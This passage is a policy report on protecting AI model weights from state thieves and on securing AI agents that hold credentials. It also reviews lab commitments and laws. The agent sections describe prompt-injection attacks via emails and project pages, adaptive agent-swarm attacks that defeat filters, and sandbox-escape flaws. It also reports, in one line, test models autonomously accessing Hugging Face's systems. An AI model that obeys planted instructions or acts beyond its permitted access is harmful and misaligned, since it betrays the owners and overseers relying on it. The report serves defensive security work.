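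RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords, tampered packages and fake job candidates. Others are physical, from planting a small device in an office to an armed break-in. RAND scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Eight are probably feasible only for capable states, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered them.

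A lab has to defend against every type of attack at once. Excellent software security doesn't help if a state can bribe a cleaner, and protecting one copy of the weights can be pointless if the lab has forgotten about another.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL4 and SL5 measures are therefore a compromise between very different views, and nobody has tested them as a package against a real operation of that kind.

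RAND offers its measures as a guide, so a lab that has implemented every measure for SL3 may still not meet that level. The levels also cover only weights, so a lab could protect its weights very well and still lose the training code and research notes that would help a country like China build its own model.

The scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that some attacks might become much easier, which has probably happened. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. They weren't working for a state and had far fewer resources than one. If three people with a good model can do work that used to need a large team, more attackers now belong in RAND's higher classes than in 2024.

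### What the known attacks would have called for

RAND grades operations by their resources, not by the attackers' nationality, and state hackers run many operations with few resources. The levels below are estimates based on RAND's definitions, not RAND's own ratings. They show the security a lab would have needed to protect its weights from the same attackers making the same effort.

| Attack | Estimated level | Main reason |
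|---|---|---|
| Fake interviews by HexagonalRodent | SL2 | Little effort spent on each target |
| The Axios, TanStack and PromptMink packages | SL2 | Not aimed at any particular lab |
| SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff | SL2 | Ordinary email security blocked the messages to work addresses |
| North Korean workers hired under false names | SL3 | The attacker is an insider |
| Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files | SL3 | The attacker is an insider |
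| Mastra's second backdoor; the altered Claude Code settings | SL3 or SL4 | A state group continued inside chosen networks |
| The Binance theft | SL4 | Months of work against one company |
| UNC6508's spying on research organisations | SL4 | Some intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year |

The SL2 ratings for the poisoned packages are the easiest to misread. Sapphire Sleet infected one of OpenAI's build tasks with an attack that was not aimed at the company. If the group had noticed that it had reached OpenAI and assigned its best people to get further, OpenAI would have needed SL4 security.

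None of the attacks clearly needed SL5 security to stop, partly because such operations are rare and partly because the victims seldom learn of them. The Binance theft shows that North Korea can keep up a long campaign when the prize is large enough. RAND cites an old estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. After the freezes, the Binance thieves still had more than four times the higher figure. The regime could probably afford a serious attempt on a lab's weights, though so far it has had better uses for its hackers.

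A lab at SL3 should withstand most of the attacks in the table, but it would still be exposed to the kind of operation a state would mount to steal weights. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The cheapest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies of them. Copies may sit on the machines that trained the model, in backups, on the servers that answer customers and on forgotten test machines, and a thief needs only the least protected one. For SL2, RAND therefore recommends that labs move all copies to a small number of monitored systems. Most other protections also depend on knowing where the weights are.

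The lab can then reduce the number of people who can open the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Frontier labs employ many people whose work depends on the model, and researchers who have to ask permission for every experiment will run fewer.

Much of this disagreement goes away if staff can use the weights without being able to copy them. At SL3, even authorised people work through a program that lets them request particular operations, such as running a test, but not download the file. A North Korean hacker who took over a researcher's laptop could still do whatever the researcher could, but couldn't simply copy the model. The program becomes an obvious target, so RAND wants it to be as small as possible and to use very little outside code, which would also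 leave fewer packages for an attacker to poison.

For the most sensitive operations, RAND recommends approval by more than one person. If moving the weights to a new data centre requires two signatures, a single dishonest employee can't do it, and neither can a hacker with one employee's password. Bybit's wallet also required several people's approval, but the thieves emptied it anyway. A second signature helps only if the second person can see, on a device the attacker doesn't control, what they are approving. That person also needs time to check each request, because an engineer who gets 40 a day is likely to start approving them without looking.

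### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are so large, a lab can try to make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At SL4 the hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls the software still can't exceed it. The experts disagreed about this measure too. Some called it incredibly useful and thought labs could introduce it without much harm to honest users, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

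Its value depends on how small a thief can make the file. In January 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues) tested this. Companies already compress models up to about four-fold, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief doesn't, because they can restore it after the theft. Without that requirement, the researchers compressed a small open-weight model about 16-fold, and after some retraining, its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge was only 1.6% lower. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

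Suppose a model takes up 3.2 terabytes and an intruder can send out 20 gigabytes a day without standing out. The theft would take 160 days. If the lab has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder on any given day, the intruder has about a 20% chance of finishing before being noticed. If the model is compressed 16-fold, the theft takes ten days and the chance of success rises to about 90%. To get back to 160 days, the lab would have to cut the amount an intruder can send out from 20 gigabytes a day to 1.25.

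Brown and colleagues did a similar calculation for a model like GPT-4 and found that compression could cut the time needed to extract the weights from months to days. They assume the intruder has no physical access to the building but has already reached the unencrypted weights, which is the hardest part of the theft. They also assume the chance of detection is the same every day, although a lab that has just found one intruder will look harder for others.

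The 16-fold compression figure is slightly generous, since the storage the researchers report for each weight implies a reduction of nearly 14-fold. They tested small models, not frontier ones. They suggest that much larger models might compress more than 100-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on how well such a model performs afterwards. Still, a lab would be unwise to assume that a thief needs to steal the full file.

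A lab can't tighten the limit on outgoing data indefinitely, because its answers to customers have to get out too. Pictures, speech and video take up far more space than text, so as people use models for these, the lab has to allow more outgoing data, which makes stolen weights easier to hide. The lab can reduce the problem by keeping models that only its staff use on separate machines, where there is less traffic and the limit can be lower.

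### Three defences for the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also examined three ways of changing the weights to make theft harder or less rewarding:

- The lab can try to make the model harder to compress, which would restore some of the value of a limit on outgoing data.
- With a "moving target" defence, the lab keeps changing how the weights appear on the server, so that an intruder has more trouble finding and collecting them.
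- A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that lets the lab prove afterwards that a model is a stolen copy of its own.

The researchers found all three promising but preferred the watermark, which is cheap and fairly hard to remove. It is a good choice for a company worried about a competitor, because a rival that sells a stolen model has to let other people use it and may be taken to court.

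A watermark is less useful against a state, because an intelligence service can run stolen weights on its own computers without showing them to anyone, and it has little reason to fear a lawsuit. If the weights leaked again or another government got a copy, the watermark would be strong evidence of a theft that might otherwise only be suspected.

### Keeping weights protected in use

Encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit across a network, but the chip that runs the model has to work with the unencrypted numbers, so the weights are exposed while the model is running. Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap. The hardware isolates part of the machine, encrypts data on the way in and out, and keeps out even the people who run the data centre, which matters to a lab that rents its computers from a cloud company.

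This was one of the few measures RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on. It wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024, but they thought it was feasible in the near term.

Two years later the hardware exists, but *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes its limits. The weights are still unencrypted inside the chip's memory. The hardware controls which programs may read them, which stops an intruder who has only got into the software but may not stop somebody who can physically tamper with the machine. Every machine that handles the model must also be protected, because a single unprotected one undoes the protection. Answers take roughly 10–20% longer with the protection on, and most models that serve customers run without it.

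Jain and colleagues propose a software defence that is meant to make theft harder by scrambling how the weights are laid out in memory, so that a stolen snapshot is difficult to piece together. They have a reason to emphasize the gaps in confidential computing, but they present their method as an addition to it and say it can't stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

This kind of hardware is hardest to secure against states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered using it to let two countries check each other's models without seeing the weights. They warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, which in their scenario might have the machine in its own building. A lab's guards and cameras make physical tampering much harder, so a lab needs both the hardware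 and physical security.

### What has changed since 2024

In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues set out a research and policy agenda in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society which AI security work was most important and which gave the best value for money.

These experts thought the most important item was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. This is a shift from the 2024 study, which dealt with what a company could do by itself. Deterrence needs a government that can identify who was responsible and is willing to respond. Even if it works on a country with a lot of trade to lose, it may have little effect on North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions.

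Systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The module would be a specialised device that holds the weights and lets other machines use them only in approved ways. In 2024, RAND had recommended developing a very similar device for SL5.

The ranking by value for money is quite different. Its top six items include a library of security advice, a standard for testing AI companies' defences and plans for responding to incidents, and none of the six is new hardware. A lab that wants quick improvements would start with these, but they won't stop a state that can read the memory of the lab's chips.

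The agenda also treats a lab's own AI systems as possible attackers on the machines that host them, whereas RAND's five classes of attacker in 2024 were all people or organisations.

The two studies aren't independent, since Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. Lahav and two of his co-authors on the agenda work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI labs. The agenda discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. One of these is the testing standard, which ranked second for value for money. RAND had outside reviewers look for such bias, and the ranking came from a wider group of experts, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews.

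### What the highest levels would cost

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching its top security level, SL5, was "currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and RAND thought a lab would probably need help from national security agencies.

Isolation imposes the largest burden. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the lab is using them to serve customers. Guards supervise everyone who enters, and strict limits on data transfers keep even authorised staff from taking much out. Nearly all the software and hardware has to come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If something on this network breaks, an engineer can't plug in a laptop to find the fault, even when the repair is urgent.

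RAND couldn't fully solve the problem of protecting weights while serving customers. A model that answers millions of people can't be isolated from outside networks, so a lab needs hardware that lets questions in and answers out but keeps the weights inside. Until somebody builds it, labs can best protect the models they haven't released, which are also the ones whose weights a state would probably most like to have.

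Meeting SL4 also restricts how a lab works. The lab has to reduce its systems until specialists can check everything that remains, often by hand. It also has to ban unauthorised devices, periodically test its employees' honesty and vet its investors. Engineers used to installing whatever packages they need could run only approved software. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, wants labs to isolate their systems and restrict employees' access, measures that could also slow the development of their models.

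A single lab that accepts this delay may fall behind one that doesn't. The lab also gets only part of the benefit, because if a state used stolen weights for hacking, most of the victims would be outside the lab. This is the best argument for public money or legal requirements. Gekker and colleagues want governments to invest in security that companies can't justify commercially, share classified warnings, and help vet staff.

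RAND advises labs to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, since expensive hardware is wasted if an intruder can get in with a stolen password. But it advises labs that have to move up several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest. The hardware module is probably a good example, since RAND recommended work on such a device in 2024 and the July 2026 agenda still lists it as something to design and build.

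## Securing AI agents that hold credentials

A state that can't steal a lab's weights may still be able to misuse the AI agents that the lab or any other organisation runs. The North Korean groups exploited coding agents, but companies also use agents to answer customers, pay invoices and book travel. An agent is most dangerous to its owner when it reads text from outsiders, holds credentials such as passwords or API keys, and can act on its own.

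Removing any one of these makes an attack much weaker. If an agent reads email but holds no credentials, a stranger can trick it into writing a misleading summary but not into paying a bill. An agent that pays bills but reads only the finance department's instructions is hard for strangers to reach.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the material that a small open-weight model read while working as an agent. On office tasks that only involved reading, such as summarising a calendar, the model never followed them. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when its job was to send money and 58% when it was to post messages. The researchers used only eight tasks of each kind and one weak model, so the percentages may not apply to stronger agents.

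AI agents that hold credentials are particularly good targets for a patient attacker. A criminal who fails to trick an agent will usually try another victim, while an intelligence service can keep trying the same one for months. Once it succeeds, it may be able to use the agent's credentials to get into other systems, and the intrusion can look like the agent's ordinary work.

### An agent that reads the support inbox

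Suppose the company with the lunch page starts selling it to other firms, whose staff email complaints. One person writes that the menu labels a lamb dish vegetarian. An agent reads the inbox, finds each mistake in the code repository and corrects it, which saves the engineers about 50 dull tasks a week.

An attacker could email an agent a message that reports a real spelling mistake and also tells it to send out the repository's keys or weaken the login page. Researchers from the security company Novee demonstrated a similar attack in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they showed a single untrusted message on a software project's page could compromise automated work done by coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

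The table shows what each protection would take away from the attacker in the lunch company's case.

| Protection | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access to other repositories, and to this one next week | Changing the lunch page while the key works |
| Isolation | The rest of the machine, and most ways to send data out | Misusing the mailbox and repository, which the agent needs |
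| Human approval | Unseen changes to the product | Making a harmful change look dull |
| Review of configuration files | Instructions that last beyond one session | Misleading the agent during that session |
| Checks on packages | Installation of the attacker's own package | Poisoning a package the company already trusts |
| Records | The chance to hide which email caused which change | Finishing before anybody looks |

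### Why a better model isn't enough

The lunch company could use a model that is good at ignoring instructions in emails. Models have become much better at this. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks devised by people in a public contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

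The Google DeepMind researchers then made the test harder. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts to make the target model take one harmless action that the user hadn't asked for, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, held out for 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and for all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, held out in only 1%.

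These figures probably overstate the danger to Gemini users, because the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. A model may also obey a harmless instruction more readily than one to steal keys. But a series of harmless-looking steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, can amount to a ransomware attack.

Attack success depended heavily on which AI model the attacker used. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while open-weight models succeeded in at most about 3%. A hacking group that relies on open-weight models, which no provider can switch off, would therefore have had little success against the most robust model. Defenders may lose this advantage, since open-weight models are improving and some state-linked groups can already get commercial accounts.

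Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. A company might notice 100 strange emails, but a state can test attacks on its own copy of a similar agent and send only the message that worked best.

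Companies can also add a filter that looks for malicious instructions before the agent reads them. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted when they failed. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked every attack in a fixed test on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks got through 28% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues report that earlier researchers broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. A product that blocks every attack on a fixed list may therefore do badly against an attacker who adapts.

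Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user's request is vague. An agent told to "deal with the inbox" has to take its instructions from the emails, including the attacker's, whereas one told to correct misspelt dishes has less reason to touch the login page. The lunch company can therefore reduce its risk by making its request more specific, though this alone won't stop a determined attacker.

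### Credentials that open little and expire soon

Limits on what an agent can do still work after an attacker has completely fooled the model. For example, if an agent that orders lunch has a key that doesn't open the payroll system, an attacker's email can't make the agent open it.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions. It cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though that attack may have been weak. Ma and colleagues separately found that Progent withstood attacks that adapted to the defences, while several filters and other defences did not. Narisetty's company sells security tools built on the same principle, so it has an interest in the result, but both tests suggest that Progent helps.

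*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports checks outside the model. It describes more than 20,000 attacks that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when an ordinary program checked the answers before delivery. The lunch company could check outgoing emails for its keys in the same way. Recognising a subtly weakened login page is much harder because there is no fixed string to look for.

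Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when the agent needs them, and replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job ends. This should hinder spies in particular, since they often want to regain access later. It does less against a fast attack. The TanStack attackers needed their short-lived credential for only a few minutes. Credentials therefore also need narrow permissions.

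The agencies also warn against checking an agent's permissions only once. In their hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then approve payments with the agent's authority.

### Isolation from the rest of the machine

An isolated agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer with access only to what the task requires. The lunch agent could run on a machine that holds only the lunch repository and connects only to that repository and the mailbox. An attacker who took over the agent would find no browser passwords or other projects, and would have no direct way to reach an outside server.

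The attacker could still ask the agent to put the source code in a reply, because answering customers is part of its job. The company can mostly prevent this by limiting the agent to a few prepared replies, though these will be rather stiff.

A sandbox also has to work as designed. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported in September that eight flaws in seven coding agents let a tampered project run commands outside the sandbox without approval, and that developers had fixed only half of them. Agents can also go further than their owners intended without an attacker's help. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing accessed the AI platform Hugging Face's systems autonomously.

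### What people should approve

The six agencies want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The agent's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who had manipulated it could also get it to classify every action as not needing approval.

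At the lunch company, an engineer could approve every change before it reaches customers. The attacker would then have to fool the engineer as well as the agent. But reviewing 50 changes a week at five minutes each takes more than four hours, and an engineer who has just approved 49 spelling corrections may barely look at the 50th change. A simple program could let through changes that affect only the text of a menu and send the rest to the engineer. If that leaves three a week, the engineer can read them carefully.

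This division works because a spelling correction is easy to recognise. Narisetty and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved. Many useful tasks, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, require an agent to act on what a stranger has written. Asking users to confirm each action tires them, and an attacker can try to deceive them too. The researchers know of no principled way to tell which of these tasks can be made secure.

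Agent configuration files need the same review as code, since Sapphire Sleet's hackers used one to spread malware to engineers. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra advise companies to define which of these files a project may contain, and ideally to require an automated review before any change takes effect. Requiring a second person to approve such changes would have forced the hackers to take over another account or deceive the reviewer.

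The lunch agent does not need to change its own settings, so the company should block it from doing so. Otherwise, one malicious email could add an instruction to those settings that the agent follows every morning.

An AI model that checks files for malicious instructions has to read them, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that such a model is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. It is more useful for flagging suspicious files for a reviewer than for approving files.

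### Where packages and add-ons come from

An attacker who can't get the agent to reveal a key may recommend that it install a package that supposedly fixes the customer's problem. The agencies advise companies to let agents use only approved versions of approved tools. This would have kept out PromptMink's bait unless a person had approved it. The agencies also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format for descriptions that leaves out such language.

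Approving a version of an add-on helps only if the agent then installs that version. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security company Air Security found in September 2026 that four widely used coding agents requested the reviewed version of an add-on but never confirmed that they had received it. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Whoever controlled the add-on's project could supply different code without the user clicking anything.

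Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw by adding one extra check. Microsoft had not added it by 21 September, and Google won't because it is retiring the Gemini CLI. Even with the check, an approved list can't protect a company from malware that its reviewers missed.

### Records of what the agent did

Records help a company find out how far an attack went, though they don't stop it. In the agencies' purchasing example, the logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity. A log line that reads "agent changed login page" would be just as unhelpful to the lunch company. If the record also shows which email the agent had just read, an investigator can find the sender's other messages and every change that followed them. One of the PromptMink cases lacked this kind of detail, so the project's history doesn't show whether Claude or a person chose the bait package.

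An attacker who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. The agencies therefore recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. They concede that full records of an agent's work are large, repetitive and therefore hard to search. Deleting them early saves money but hinders investigations of state hackers. A company that kept logs for only 30 days could not have reconstructed how one of UNC6508's year-long intrusions began. Logs kept for longer also need protection because they contain customers' emails.

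### How much usefulness is left

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An agent that can change a product's code probably doesn't meet these conditions, even if it mostly corrects minor text errors, and neither do many of the coding agents that companies already use.

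There is some evidence that an agent with so few permissions isn't worth having. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the agent completed 45% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27% with it. With Progent, it also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Ma and colleagues found that most existing defences either greatly reduced usefulness or weren't secure.

But the effect on task completion varies a great deal. On banking tasks, Progent cut successful attacks from 19% to 1.9%, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The entire drop in completed tasks came from office and messaging work. CaMeL, a research system that tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts its use accordingly, completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The CaMeL test used a much stronger model than the Progent test, so the results don't show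 which system is better.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better ways of setting agents' permissions third in importance among all AI security work. They ranked a framework for managing agents' risks tenth in importance but fourth in value for money. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, though the ranking reflects the wider group's views.

Splitting the work between two agents can preserve more of the usefulness. The agencies suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. At the lunch company, one agent could read the emails without holding any credentials and fill in a short form with the name of the dish and the correct spelling. A second agent could change the code without seeing the emails. A simple program could reject any form longer than a few words, leaving the attacker very little room for instructions.

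This works well for "vegetarian lamb", but a customer who reports that the page freezes whenever two people order soup has to explain the problem in ordinary sentences, which don't fit in a short form. The company can either pay an engineer to read that email or let the second agent read it and accept more risk.

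## What AI developers and governments have committed to do

The six agencies' guidance on AI agents is voluntary, as are most of the security measures that AI developers have announced. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law.

### What Anthropic promises

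In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3, which it described as guarding its model weights against non-state attackers. They include limiting outgoing data, controlling the software on staff computers and requiring two people to authorise certain actions. The standard did not cover state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted the company. That month Anthropic also stopped covering threats from any employee working for a state, having previously excluded only the highly sophisticated ones.

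Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from its models was many people getting unrestricted help with chemical or biological weapons. It thought a jailbreak of the public model was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. That argument is fair for these weapons, but it has little bearing on a state that wants to use the weights for hacking.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still firmly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risks acceptable. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

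Anthropic mostly recommends protections against states rather than committing to them. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state hacking groups. This recommendation covers models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons, and models that could do the work of large research teams, including AI research teams. Anthropic commits to keeping its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to completing research projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers.

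Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. For weight security, this argument is strongest when several labs have equally good models, because a state that can't steal one lab's weights can steal another's. It is much weaker when one lab is ahead, since the state has nowhere else to get an equal model. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

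In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its current measures to keep its model weights "highly protected against most attackers". It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but on these dates it could meet its broadest security goal several months after its models gain that ability.

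Anthropic is also studying whether it could work on isolated networks, as RAND recommends for SL5. In May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and was measuring how much isolation would slow its researchers, but it had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

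Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's security goals are not real commitments. Publishing them still has some value because outsiders can see when they change. Anthropic announced, for example, that it had moved the deadline for the isolation project from May to September. But a company that misses a goal it set for itself faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

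### Who checks Anthropic's security

Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its chief executive and another senior employee decide whether the assessment is adequate. An outside review is required only when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms.

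About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The reviewer doesn't examine whether the measures worked, so the company could pass even if a capable spy could steal its model weights.

Anthropic has also given outside evaluators "employee-like access". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. METR mainly tests what AI models can do, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Neither is an obvious choice to test whether a state could break into the network, which is a job for professional penetration testers.

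### How other developers compare

The table compares Anthropic's current position with commitments that five other developers published in 2024 and 2025. Companies often revise such documents, so the other five developers' current commitments may be stronger or weaker.

| Company and date | Attackers it plans for | Are states included? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Most attackers" | No promise; recommends SL4 to the industry |
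| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Yes at SL4, as a recommendation |
| xAI, 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No RAND level | Unclear |
| Meta, 2025 | No RAND level | Unclear |
| Zhipu, 2024 | Insiders and hackers in general | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) makes the clearest use of RAND's security levels. It assigns SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass harm, SL3 to models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 to models that automate it. Google, like Anthropic, presents these measures as recommendations for the industry, because they do less good if only one developer adopts them.

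OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security controls for its more dangerous models, and an internal group advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) limits access to a dangerous model to a small number of people. For the most dangerous models, Meta promises protection against theft only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition could excuse many gaps in protection, since almost any defense against a state costs money or slows researchers down.

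Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and 15 other companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. The promise matters less for Zhipu than for Anthropic because Zhipu publicly releases the weights of many of its models, so a thief would get those only a few months early.

A lab that promises security only against non-state attackers can still stop some state attacks. Sapphire Sleet works for a state, but waiting a day before installing new packages would have kept its Axios malware out of OpenAI. The promised security fails when a state targets one lab persistently.

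### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the aim is to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the models to projects that include alignment. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the delay may last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

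CyberScoop describes this as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models, but it did so because its filters against misuse weren't good enough.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the announcement but thinks it doesn't go far enough. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, predicts that delaying the training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

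That estimate measures how much later dangerous models will arrive, not how much safer the weights will be. Six weeks is enough time to change the settings that let poisoned packages into OpenAI, or to find and delete forgotten copies of a model, but far too little to build an isolated network. The security team will have more than six weeks before there is a finished model to steal, because pretraining usually takes months.

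Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei concerns China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei's position makes weight security more important, because if China could steal each new American model shortly after training ended, American companies would bear the cost of staying ahead without gaining much of a lead.

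### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines that hold it. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they aim to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

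The code therefore covers attacks by states only if a company expects them. OpenAI could hardly claim that it doesn't, since it has disclosed emails from SweetSpecter and malware that investigators trace to Sapphire Sleet. A smaller developer with no known incidents could make that claim more easily. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report serious breaches, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them.

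California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't mention state attackers. A developer could apparently comply by committing to protect its weights only against criminals and then doing so.

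SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report an intelligence service that copied a model and used it for spying. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal law that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, though a lab could report only the thefts it noticed. This would be an improvement, because the lab's competitors and the government need to know about a theft before anybody gets hurt.

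New York also requires safety frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The paper lists "well-resourced state actors" among the attackers who want model weights. Companies that support regulation may benefit from it, and Anthropic already publishes most of what it wants the law to require.

The defence act that the US Congress passed in December 2025 deals with state attackers more directly. It requires the Department of Defense to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and the NSA to produce guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The standards can bind companies through their contracts, but they don't apply to a lab that sells nothing to the department, and companies are free to ignore the guidance.

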